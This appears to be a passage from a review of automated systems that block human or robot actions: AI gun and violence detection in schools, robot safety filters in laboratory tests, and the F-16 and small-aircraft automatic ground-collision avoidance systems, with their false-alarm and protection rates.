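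The most useful field figures come from Baltimore County's school system in Maryland, which uses software from the company Omnilert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports findings by the state's Inspector General for Education. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it passed on to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These figures imply that fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flags led to a police call. The other flags were not all mistakes, since some involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. But a lock that acted on every flag would nearly always act unnecessarily.

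These figures don't show how many guns the cameras missed. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. No court has ruled on the claim.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. According to a later lawsuit, the software put the probability at 90%. The company's monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on.

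Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the response. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. Body-camera footage described by WMAR-2 News shows police ordering people to the ground, then handcuffing and searching Allen.

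The principal did not notice the cancellation until after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds. The Baltimore Banner reports that fifteen people received the alert, and that the principal opened the video from a text message and paused it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation.

Accounts of the original mistake differ. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including how the bag was lit. The Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The Inspector General found no sign of bias, because the software detects objects and not race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes bias played a part. The grandfather also asked whether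 the principal would have called the police about white students. Software that does not use race can still make more mistakes with one group than another, and testing for this would require comparing its error rates across groups.

People caught the software's mistake within two minutes, but the alert stayed on phones after they had cancelled it. If the flag had triggered a weapon lock directly, the lock would have taken effect before anyone could correct the mistake, and a person about to fire can't wait two minutes for a review.

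A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School. Police moved students during the search and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. In November 2026, four students from the Kenwood incident sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. The students allege that officials had no protocols to protect them from false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

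### Telling a fight from a game

AI is good at recognising obvious fights. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) asked an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which takes in images and text, whether each of 2,000 clips showed a fight. It was right 95.8% of the time. More specific questions are harder. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) asked similar models to name the type of crime in surveillance videos, and the best was right only 65% of the time.

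Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, gave a single model the pictures and sound from 799 clips, mostly from films, web videos and news, and had it decide whether a security operator should look at each one. The model scored 0.968 on F1, a measure that counts both missed violence and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With 499 violent clips in the set, that score corresponds to about 32 mistakes. The model flagged between 0% and 11% of the normal clips, depending on how many of those mistakes were false alarms. Each clip took about six seconds to process, and the model answered only after seeing the whole clip, when any violence had already happened.

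Sport and play are harder to judge. Mokhtari and colleagues told their two human annotators to answer "No" for sport played under its rules and "Unsure" for ambiguous play fighting. Most of the clips the annotators saw were clear-cut, however, so the model's high score is weak evidence of how it handles borderline cases. Another system they tested processed a description of a hockey fight in which a player struck someone with a stick, and classified it as needing no operator review. Hockey is difficult because legal collisions and real fights both involve fast contact at close range, so they look much the same on camera (*PiercingEye*, 2025).

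Sound can help to separate them. The two annotators relied on sound or speech for 86% and 94% of the clips they thought needed attention. But of the incidents they had identified using sound, an automatic sound tagger detected 76% of the shootings, 25% of the fights and 11% of the abuse, so a microphone would help a lock most after someone had already fired.

### Predicting violence from movement

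A lock needs to recognise an attack before it happens. Ganesh (2026), in *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?*, tested whether detailed body movements help a model distinguish violence from harmless close contact, such as a hug. One version of the model received only rough measurements, including how far apart people were, how fast they were approaching and whether their outlines overlapped. Other versions received the positions of joints such as elbows and wrists, and some also measured how close a wrist came to another person's head.

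None of the versions that used joint positions did better than the rough measurements, which were only weakly informative. The comparison included 15 violent videos, so it could have missed a small benefit. It also used deliberately small models, and a larger one might extract more from the same movements. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a camera system could infer a person's intentions from their posture.

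Ganesh then found a problem with the tests. A common score for such detectors is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen violent video above a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. When the detectors were given only the part of each violent video before the violence began, they kept between 39% and 91% of their advantage over guessing. For example, a detector that scored 0.80 on whole videos and kept half its advantage would score 0.65.

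Some of the clues behind this apparent success in predicting violence had nothing to do with behaviour. The violent videos sometimes contained title cards or website watermarks that the normal surveillance footage lacked. A detector that learned to recognise watermarks would be useless on a gun. Mokhtari and colleagues also used one of Ganesh's two data sets. Their model had less opportunity to learn such shortcuts because they did not train it on the data set's labels, but film clips can still contain dramatic cues that real attacks lack.

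### Telling the attacker from the victim

To allow self-defence, a weapon lock must distinguish the attacker from the victim, because a lock that blocks everyone in a fight disarms the victim too. In *A3Bench*, Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell the participants apart. They collected 2,683 clips of about six seconds each and wrote multiple-choice questions about who attacked, who was attacked and who was standing by.

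The best of 17 model configurations answered 47% of the questions correctly. In a smaller test, 34 people answered 170 of the questions and got 83.5% right. On average, the models mistook 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders for aggressors. A lock that relied on these answers would disarm more than a third of victims. Four of the stronger models also tended to report aggression where there was none, and most were right about 60% or fewer of the peaceful clips.

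The best score rose slightly, to 51%, when Baker and colleagues told the models to work out the direction of the attack and each person's role. One model's extended-reasoning version did worse than its ordinary version. The tests included GPT-5.1 but not the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model could recognise self-defence. The annotators labelled whoever had started the aggressive action as the aggressor. In a six-second clip that begins after the first punch, the person hitting back could look like the aggressor to both people and models.

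Longer recordings supply more history, but models make mistakes with those too. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) ran four AI systems on 27 British police body-camera recordings with sound, totalling 118 minutes. The footage did not adequately support between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events the systems reported. The systems also attributed 28% to 48% of remarks to the wrong kind of speaker, for example to an officer instead of a member of the public. In a self-defence case, such an error could attribute the attacker's threat to the person defending themselves.

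All four systems did worst when the audio was mostly shouting or crowd noise, which is common in real confrontations. They took 24 to 39 seconds to process each minute of footage, which is fast enough to help review a recording but much too slow to stop a punch. Mustafa and Husain advise against using the output to assess an officer's use of force without independent human and legal review.

### The missing test of justification

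No published experiment seems to have tested whether current vision-language models can judge from video that force was justified or that someone had consented to physical contact. *FriendBench* (2026) tests a related ability, whether models and people can tell if two people in a clip already know each other. But knowing this wouldn't show whether contact was consensual, since friends can assault each other and a patient may consent to surgery by a stranger.

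A direct test could work as follows:

1. Film pairs of scenes with actors, and use the same footage for the last two seconds of both. In one scene, the person about to strike has just received a threat. In the other, that person started the fight.
2. Ask lawyers who know the whole story to decide, under one country's law, whether the force is justified. Leave out scenes on which they disagree.
3. Give the models three versions of each scene: the last two seconds alone, the preceding minute with sound, and a written account of all the facts.
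4. Count an answer only if it arrives before the blow lands, and report false blocks and missed harms separately.
5. Give people the same scenes and the same deadline.

The two-second version checks the experiment for accidental clues. Because the endings are identical, a model that sees only those can get just half of them right on average. If it did better, it would probably be using a clue such as a watermark. Comparing the other two versions would show where a model fails. If it judged the written accounts well but the videos badly, the main problem would be perception, not legal reasoning.

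The pairs of scenes that test consent could show sparring partners, or a doctor examining a patient. In one version the sparring partner or patient agreed beforehand, and in the other they refused or changed their mind. Some scenes should leave the agreement off camera, to test whether a model flags consent as unclear.

The test would need about 300 scenes of justified force, with no false blocks, to support a false-block rate below 1%. Actors may not show fear or hesitation as real people do, so the researchers should also use real recordings. Mustafa and Husain have already tagged recordings in which someone later challenged the police's use of force in court or at an official hearing, though they did not score the systems on this. Rulings from such cases could provide some of the correct answers, but they may excuse honest mistakes that a lock should prevent.

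## Laboratory tests of robots that check their own actions

Gun and violence detectors only send alerts, but some laboratory robots now block their own movements. Four experiments from autumn 2026 tested safety filters on real or simulated robots. In three, the filter checked commands from a learned model, and in the fourth it checked commands from a human operator. The filters prevented many collisions, drops and simulated strikes, but none of the experiments tested whether a robot can recognise consent.

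### One check on meaning, another on motion

A robot driven by language and vision models can misunderstand its task and put a soft toy on a hot stove. It can also understand the task and still hit someone while doing it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that these failures need separate checks. Their decision gate checks the plan and can reject it, request a new one or ask the user what they meant. Their action gate checks each movement command and changes any that would break a physical limit. Both are needed because a motion filter can't tell when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model can't be relied on to react in time to prevent a collision.

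The paper gives no speeds for the two gates, but a later simulation study gives speeds for a similar pair of checks. In *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model predicted once a second whether objects near a four-legged robot, such as a loose ceiling fixture, were about to fall, and a motion filter ran every 0.02 seconds. At 1 m/s, a robot would travel a metre between predictions but only 2 cm between motion checks. The robot stayed safe in 99.3% of runs, compared with 43.3% when the filter used only objects' current positions. The language model in Iqbal's simulations was much slower and could take most of a minute.

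The model that moves the robot also works from old information. In *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026), a public robot model plans 50 movements at a time, makes 20 a second and replans after every ten, so without a motion filter it can take half a second to react to anything new. The slow model can instead identify the hazard and leave a fast filter to avoid it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes such a system, with a control loop designed to run 20 times a second.

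Kim and colleagues also warn that a decision gate built on a language model may share training data with the model it checks, and so make the same mistakes.

### Keeping a tool away from the wrong switch

Robots could spare people from operating switches near live electrical equipment, but they must avoid hitting neighboring switches. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose arms a person controlled through a virtual-reality headset. Two switches hung on a wall with the power off. The researchers marked the switches in an image from the robot's head camera, the software turned the image into a simple map, and the operator chose a target. The filter then kept the tool on the robot's wrist at least 5 cm from the other switch and the walls. The filter uses a barrier function and has no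 learned component, so it could also check an AI model's commands.

The operator completed six rounds from each of two standing positions. In every round they tried to use the target switch, then deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong one. The tool never touched the wrong switch. In 11 rounds the arm automatically returned to its starting position and waited for the operator to restart it. The operator worked the target switch in 10 rounds and failed in the two where the target had changed, apparently because the tool couldn't reach it. Twelve rounds without a wrong contact are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

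The filter altered commands in 8.45% of control cycles at one position and 26.78% at the other, probably because the tool started 28 cm from the wrong switch at the first position and 12 cm from it at the second. The operator spent part of each round trying to reach the wrong switch, so these percentages are not false-block rates. But in three rounds at the second position, the filter also corrected commands before the tool reached its closest point to the right switch, and in two of those rounds it sent the arm back. A filter that works well from one position may therefore interrupt legitimate work from another.

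Calculating a correction took an average of about 0.5 milliseconds, and at most 2.49, of each 20-millisecond control cycle. The rest of the software was slower, and the whole loop overran the cycle 461 times. The arm also lagged behind its commands, which made it cross the 5 cm limit by less than 1 mm.

Liu and colleagues tested an outdated map only in simulation, with a robot pressing a button on a panel that had moved. When the panel had shifted by 3 cm, the robot still pressed the button. When it had turned by 5 degrees, the robot completed its movements without pressing the button. Neither error led to a forbidden contact, but only two runs used an old map. A larger shift could put the wrong button where the map shows the right one.

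### Stopping a punch when a person appears

The same punch can be safe when a robot hits a training bag and dangerous when it hits a person. In *CSF*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a filter for learned models that turn a written description into whole-body movement. Its six rules, written in everyday language, forbid acts such as striking a child or kicking an animal. For each rule, the movement model generates an example of the forbidden act and a harmless alternative. When the command or the camera indicates that a rule applies, the filter shifts the planned movement away from the forbidden example and towards the harmless one. The filter needs no training of its own, but it relies on learned models to detect people, compare words and generate the examples.

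People can disguise a dangerous instruction as a harmless one, so the filter checks the scene as well as the wording. On a physical G1, the filter let the robot punch an object when nobody was nearby and redirected the punch when a person was in view. In another test, a person came into view after the robot had started a sequence of strikes at an object, and the robot stopped without completing the strike. The researchers don't report the reaction time or the number of trials, so a failure rate can't be calculated from this demonstration. A complete filter calculation took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, not counting the time the camera system needs to detect a person.

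Yang and colleagues also ran a larger test in software, with 28 pairs of dangerous and harmless commands and four movement models. They generated 2,688 clips, half of them filtered. The filter selected the intended rule in every dangerous case. Bursts of fast, extended movement, which the researchers used as a measure of danger, fell by 80% to 90%.

The filter preserved between 88% and 100% of the harmless movements, depending on the model, so it needlessly distorted up to 12%. Users might notice more changes, because the test also counted a movement as preserved if the filter had pushed it towards the harmless alternative. The software scored perfectly on selecting rules, but the researchers told it who was in each scene, so the test did not cover detection by camera.

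### Predicting what a movement will do

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned filter. Before each short series of movements, the robot's model generates rough images of the result. A small trained network then estimates the risk in 32 milliseconds, and the robot retreats if the risk is too high. The training data contained about 25,000 short series of movements, labelled mainly by what happened when a robot carried them out, such as a collision or a dropped object. Some labels depended on the meaning of an event, such as a knife reaching a person's hand, so the fast check does part of the decision gate's job for hazards like these.

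In staged tests on a physical arm, the filter cut hazardous trials from 43 to 6 out of 60. In simulation, it cut them from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the robot completed as many tasks as before. These are large improvements, but the 10% hazard rate in the physical tests is still too high for a robot to carry knives around people.

The researchers also wrote a 300-question benchmark on whether proposed movements are dangerous. Their filter scored 94.2%, compared with 72.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison favours the filter, because the general models received no examples, no definition of a hazard and no predicted images. Still, the results suggest that strong general models don't necessarily assess robot movements well.

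The filter caught 94.3% of the dangerous movements. If its overall score averages its results on dangerous and safe movements, it also flagged about 6% of the safe ones. At that rate, a robot that checked itself once a second would retreat needlessly about every 17 seconds. Everyday movements are probably easier to judge than the benchmark's, since the filter didn't reduce task success in simulation. Yang's benchmark tests commands rather than movements, and only commands about violence, so it leaves out other dangerous instructions, such as placing a hot pan on wood.

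### Holding still, retreating or correcting

A robot's behavior after a block can matter more than the rule that triggers the block. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety filter on a simulated arm that carried objects past a charged battery. A metal object can touch one terminal safely but causes a short circuit if it bridges both. A hazard was recorded whenever the carried object came within 20 mm of both terminals at once. A learned model, OpenVLA, controlled the arm, while the filter used geometric rules and exact positions from the simulator.

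With the rule held constant, the researchers compared four fallbacks over 192 attempts each:

| Fallback | Task success | Attempts with a hazard | Steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | None |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Make a small correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Try a list of alternatives, closest first | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

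Holding still after a blocked movement reduced successes by about two thirds and was no safer than retreating. A robot that stops sees nearly the same scene a moment later, so its model probably generates the same blocked movement again. Retreating changes the scene, so the model can generate a different movement.

Small corrections left much more danger because they kept the object close to the terminals. Barrier functions may have the same problem, since they also keep corrections small and a robot at the edge of the safe set has little room for error. Cao's version was only approximate and came with no guarantee.

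Retreating also helped with a second learned model and a different task. Under one rule, it reduced the hazard rate from 9.4% to 6.2%, while the other three fallbacks made no difference. When the filter's estimate of the carried object's size was wrong, typically by 10 mm, the hazard rate with retreat rose from 1.6% to 12.0% under the same kind of rule. The study used no physical robot or live battery, so a real camera's errors could make the results worse.

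### When stopping causes harm

Retreating works only if the arm has somewhere safe to go. While preparing the switch experiment, Liu and colleagues found a standing position where the arm's retreat ended 4.92 cm from the wrong switch, inside the 5 cm limit. They added a check that the retreat position is at least 10 cm away. In one round, the tool moved past the edge of the mapped switch and the filter could no longer calculate a safe command. The filter had no time limit for freezes, and the arm stayed frozen for 61 seconds until the operator ordered it back. The switch was dead, so no harm resulted, but a freeze beside a live switch could be harmful.

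A robot that is carrying something may have to choose between stopping quickly and keeping its load steady. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a robot arm holding water. When the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the software took the liquid into account, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. For an arm slowing evenly from 1 m/s, the gentler stop would need about 7 cm more space. The software therefore needs to have identified the liquid before someone steps in front of the robot.

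Kim and colleagues imagine a child walking towards a robot that is carrying a hot pan. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan still in its hand. They propose that the robot instead slow down, increase its distance from the child from 0.3 to 1 metre and put the pan down further away. The decision gate would let the robot continue as long as the action gate could maintain that distance. This seems the better response, but they did not test it in the paper.

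An abrupt stop can also make a robot drop its load or lose its balance. The switch experiment could show little about falls, because the G1 stood in place and the filter controlled only its arms. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can also push a learned model into situations unlike its training demonstrations, where it may then behave less reliably. The paper's remedy is to train the model on more varied demonstrations.

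Tsai and colleagues would count a failed drink delivery as a safety success if the robot set the drink down without hurting anyone. Tests that record only whether the robot refused or stopped would not distinguish that outcome from a spill.

### What the robots treat as permission

In the switch experiment, the operator gives permission by choosing a target. The operator can change the target only while the system is paused, and must give an explicit command to resume after the arm retreats. Because the operator authorises the action in advance, the filter only has to check distance. It doesn't check whether the operator chose the correct switch or had orders to use it, which is left to the electricity company's procedures.

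A filter can also allow too much contact. In a simulated version of the task, Liu and colleagues had a robot press a button with its index finger. When the filter allowed any part of the robot to touch the target, another finger hit the button's guard in three of nine runs. When it allowed only the index fingertip to touch the button, and only at the right stage of the task, the robot made no forbidden contact in any of the nine runs.

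Yang's filter treats a person's presence as a reason to forbid a strike, and the person has no way to permit one. The filter in *WAtcher* does not represent permission. It learned to classify a knife touching a hand as dangerous, regardless of who is holding the knife or why.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that a household robot should inspect a scene again or question the user when it is unsure, and that it should keep safety rules separate from requests. A guest could ask the robot to fetch something, but couldn't cancel the homeowner's rule against entering a certain room. They did not test these proposals in experiments. Questioning the user takes time, so it suits a decision gate before the task begins better than an action gate during a movement.

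None of the four experiments included a person who had agreed to be touched. Yang's rules would probably stop a robot from sparring with a willing partner, and under the labels in *WAtcher*, a surgeon's first cut would be a hazard. Care robots have the same problem, because washing or lifting a patient requires contact that would be wrong if the patient refused.

The fingertip rule may be the most useful starting point. A similar filter could let a care robot touch a patient's forearm with a sponge during a wash while blocking all other contact. Staff would still have to get the patient's consent, and the patient would need a way to withdraw it.

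## Flight tests of automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in ordinary service on the F-16 fighter since 2014, whereas robots have so far blocked their own movements mainly in laboratories. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot and steers away. It is the best-documented case of a machine taking control from a person to prevent physical harm. It follows fixed rules and has no learned component.

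The system is meant to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA.

### How the F-16 system takes control

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice called out "altitude, altitude", and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious. At about the time of the third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled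 it upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

Throughout a flight, the system repeats these steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery started now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin.
3. If the path clears the margin, it does nothing.
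4. If the path is about to touch the margin, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a form of runtime assurance in which a human is the main controller and the system simulates the fallback, a pull-up. Because the system predicts the path of that recovery rather than the pilot's current path, a pilot can dive steeply at a hill without interference as long as a pull-up would still work.

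Pilots can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off, so it would not stop a pilot who was determined to crash. It still works in the cases that matter most, when the pilot is unconscious and can't override it.

### Three principles, in order

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and, last, avoid collision, even though that is the system's purpose.

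A false block can itself cause a crash, and pilots turn off systems that annoy them. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that pilots of small aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that go off too readily. If a system prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but 30% of pilots switch it off, it would prevent about 69% of crashes overall. A system that prevents only 90% would prevent more crashes overall if every pilot left it on.

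The ranking also determines what the system should do when its data are poor. LeClair and colleagues recommend that it go into standby if its position, altitude or airspeed readings become too inaccurate. This leaves the pilot without protection, but it keeps the aircraft from swerving to avoid a hill that isn't there. The gun lock proposed by Bringsjord and colleagues instead intervenes by default, blocking the shot when it lacks proof.

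### Measuring the nuisance budget

Earlier developers used height above the ground to decide when an intervention came too soon. The Auto GCAS team used time instead, and measured it in flight. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

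The team used these flights to work out when a takeover would stop seeming premature. The system has to act within the "nuisance budget", the time between that moment and the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground.

Suppose the time allowed is 1.5 seconds. The jet in the 2016 dive was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would fall about 1,350 feet in that time. A jet in a gentle descent at 50 feet a second would descend only 75 feet. A height limit of 75 feet would be useless in a steep dive, and raising it to 1,350 feet would interrupt ordinary low flying.

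The time margin also has to cover delays and prediction errors. If these could total two seconds, the designers would have to choose between a system that annoys pilots and one that sometimes acts too late.

Pilots accepted a takeover only if it was aggressive and timely. These requirements are linked because a harder pull-up can start later. How hard an aircraft can pull up depends on its aerodynamics, but the time limit was the same for all aircraft, and a single equation could approximate it. Pilots also left more room when they were less sure of the situation, for example in turbulence or poor visibility.

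The pilots in these flights were alert and approached the terrain on purpose. They suited the measurement because alert pilots are the most likely to resent a takeover. Less experienced pilots may want the system to act earlier.

### What pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and its use of a manoeuvre that matched their training. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move toward each other as a takeover approaches, which helped the pilots anticipate it.

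Auto GCAS probably gets a better reception than the lane-change block in Inagaki and Sheridan's simulator because it rarely blocks anything the pilot wants to do.

Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) studied operational F-16 pilots in the first year of *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that the display could change how pilots flew. Most pilots nevertheless seemed to trust the system about as much as it deserved. They kept a healthy scepticism, blamed faults on hardware, and gained trust as the system saved lives. To the researchers' surprise, pilots did not think that an activation damaged anyone's reputation. Embarrassment would have given them a reason to switch the system off.

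The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Its page is undated, but the count is probably more recent than 2021, when an Air Force release reported 11 pilots saved. The system was still in use in May 2026, when Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed crews maintaining it.

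Counting an incident as a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That is easy to believe of an unconscious student in a dive, but less certain for a distracted pilot who might have looked up in time. Lockheed Martin also doesn't report how many takeovers were unneeded, so its figures can't show how often the system makes false blocks in service.

### A version for small aircraft

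Small private aircraft crash far more often than airliners. In the United States, their accidents killed 414 people in 2019, according to *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, a report for the FAA by Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025). They cite an estimate that automatic ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents, saving about 110 lives a year. The gain may now be smaller. Viola (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that displays showing pilots the terrain had already cut the rate of fatal ground collisions by about 80%, without any new FAA rule.

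A small aircraft can't copy the fighter's manoeuvre because its autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g. In any pull-up, 1 g only supports the aircraft's weight, so a 5 g pull-up leaves 4 g to stop the descent. A 2 g pull-up leaves 1 g, and in a shallow dive it needs about four times as much height.

NASA's version checks three escape maneuvers: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It waits until the last workable maneuver is about to fail, then flies that one. If a ridge ahead rules out a straight climb but a climbing turn to the right would still work, the system does not take control.

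After an escape, the F-16 system immediately hands control back to the pilot. For small aircraft, LeClair and colleagues instead recommend that the system keep climbing in the direction in which the danger cleared, because the pilot may still be confused. They advise against levelling off, which could leave the aircraft pointing at the same hill.

### 98% protection in simulation

Hook and colleagues tested the NASA software on a simulated Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft. They generated 64,493 random starting conditions over southern California and had one autopilot fly the aircraft towards the ground. When the software detected danger, a second autopilot flew the escape manoeuvre.

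The software took over in 49,804 runs, and the aircraft hit the ground in 771 of them, a protection rate of 98.45%. The remaining runs had neither a takeover nor a crash, except for one that the researchers discarded because it began too close to the terrain.

Many of the failures happened in mountains and near stall speed, where the aircraft has little power to climb. Left turns succeeded slightly less often than right turns (96.6% against 98.8%), probably because the software predicted their paths less accurately. In most runs the aircraft cleared the ground by more than the intended 50-foot margin, which suggests the software often acted earlier than necessary.

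### Unneeded takeovers on a third of real flights

To measure false blocks, Hook and colleagues ran the software on recorded tracks of 8,241 Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. The software would have taken control at least once in 34% of the flights. In total, it would have taken control 6,757 times in 3,377 flight hours, or about twice an hour.

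Most of these takeovers happened near airports, because landing is the only time pilots intend to touch the ground. The software has a map of rectangles around runways and does not act inside them. In the March data, this raised the share of flights without a takeover from 40% to 66%. But many aircraft triggered the system just outside a rectangle while lining up to land.

Training flights made the problem worse. In a touch-and-go landing, a pilot lands, takes off again without stopping, and circles back to land again, so one badly placed rectangle can trigger the software on every circuit. About 4% of flights had five or more takeovers. Practice emergency landings away from runways also triggered takeovers, because the software had no rectangle there. The researchers judged some of those takeovers justified, so the 34% figure slightly overstates the false blocks.

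Data errors caused others. Some satellite positions placed an aircraft beside the runway when the aircraft was probably on it. In fewer than 1% of the runs, the recorded altitude dropped almost to zero within seconds. The researchers also had to estimate each aircraft's bank angle from its track, and they did not account for wind. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for the true rate to be tolerable.

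A fighter's collision-avoidance system can treat lowered wheels as a sign that the pilot intends to land. Nearly all Cessna 172s have fixed wheels, so they lack this form of advance authorisation. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing automatic takeovers within a set distance of any airstrip. This would reduce false blocks but leave pilots unprotected from hills near the airport.

LeClair and colleagues had better results with a different version of the software on a real aircraft. In 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours, they reported few unnecessary takeovers, and the system avoided the terrain when they recreated past accidents. They also found critical deficiencies in the software. Test pilots following a plan probably flew more predictably than the students around Van Nuys.

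### How many mistakes regulators might accept

LeClair and colleagues took most of their proposed limits from systems that prevent mid-air collisions. They distinguish a nuisance, where the system works as designed but didn't need to act, from an erroneous activation, where a fault such as a map error triggers the system.

| Type of mistake | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
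| Nuisance, flying continuously at low altitude in mountainous terrain | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |

The two takeovers an hour in the replayed flights are 20 times the loosest nuisance limit. This comparison is rough because the study sets no separate hourly limit for landing. The study also treats the last limit both as a rate per flight hour and as a chance per rescue attempt, so it is unclear how that limit applies. If it applies per attempt, the simulated failure rate of 1.55% is about 15 times the limit.

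The study measures overall benefit as the risk of a crash with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose 100 crashes would happen without the system. With it, 10 happen in conditions it doesn't cover, 2 happen because an escape maneuver fails, and the system causes 3 new ones. The ratio is 15/100, or 0.15, and anything below 1 is an improvement. The ratio has to include new crashes because automatic systems can cause them, as the Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed.

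A system could meet the proposed limits on dangerous false activations and still cause more fatal accidents than it prevents. LeClair and colleagues give a baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. If the system could prevent 26% of those, it would prevent about one every 390,000 hours. A system that only just met the en-route limit would cause more than it prevented if over a quarter of its dangerous false activations were fatal. Near airports, where the limit is ten times looser, about one in 40 would be enough. Visibility matters because a pilot on a clear day can see that the takeover is wrong and disconnect the system, while a pilot in cloud first has to check other instruments.

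Testers would need about 3,000 flight hours without a nuisance to show that nuisances occur less than once in 1,000 hours, but the test flights totaled 61 hours. Replaying recorded flights can supply the needed hours cheaply. For dangerous faults, which must be much rarer, LeClair and colleagues rely on large numbers of simulations.

They also found that existing standards for ground-warning systems poorly predict what annoys pilots. The standards allow an alert about 31 seconds before recovery would become impossible for an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute. Test pilots complained about activations that met the standards. LeClair and colleagues suggest that an automatic takeover with 4 to 10 seconds left to recover would be acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot.

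### What carries over to learned monitors

Avoiding the ground is an unusually easy problem to automate. The ground stays where the map shows it and almost no pilot wants to hit it, so Auto GCAS rarely has to infer what the pilot intends. The exception is landing, when most of the false blocks occurred. This is a bad sign for monitors that must infer intent all the time, such as a gun lock that tries to recognise self-defence.

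A learned model might recognise a landing from the shape of the approach more reliably than a rule based on a rectangle on a map. But it might also mistake a disoriented pilot's descent for a landing and fail to intervene.

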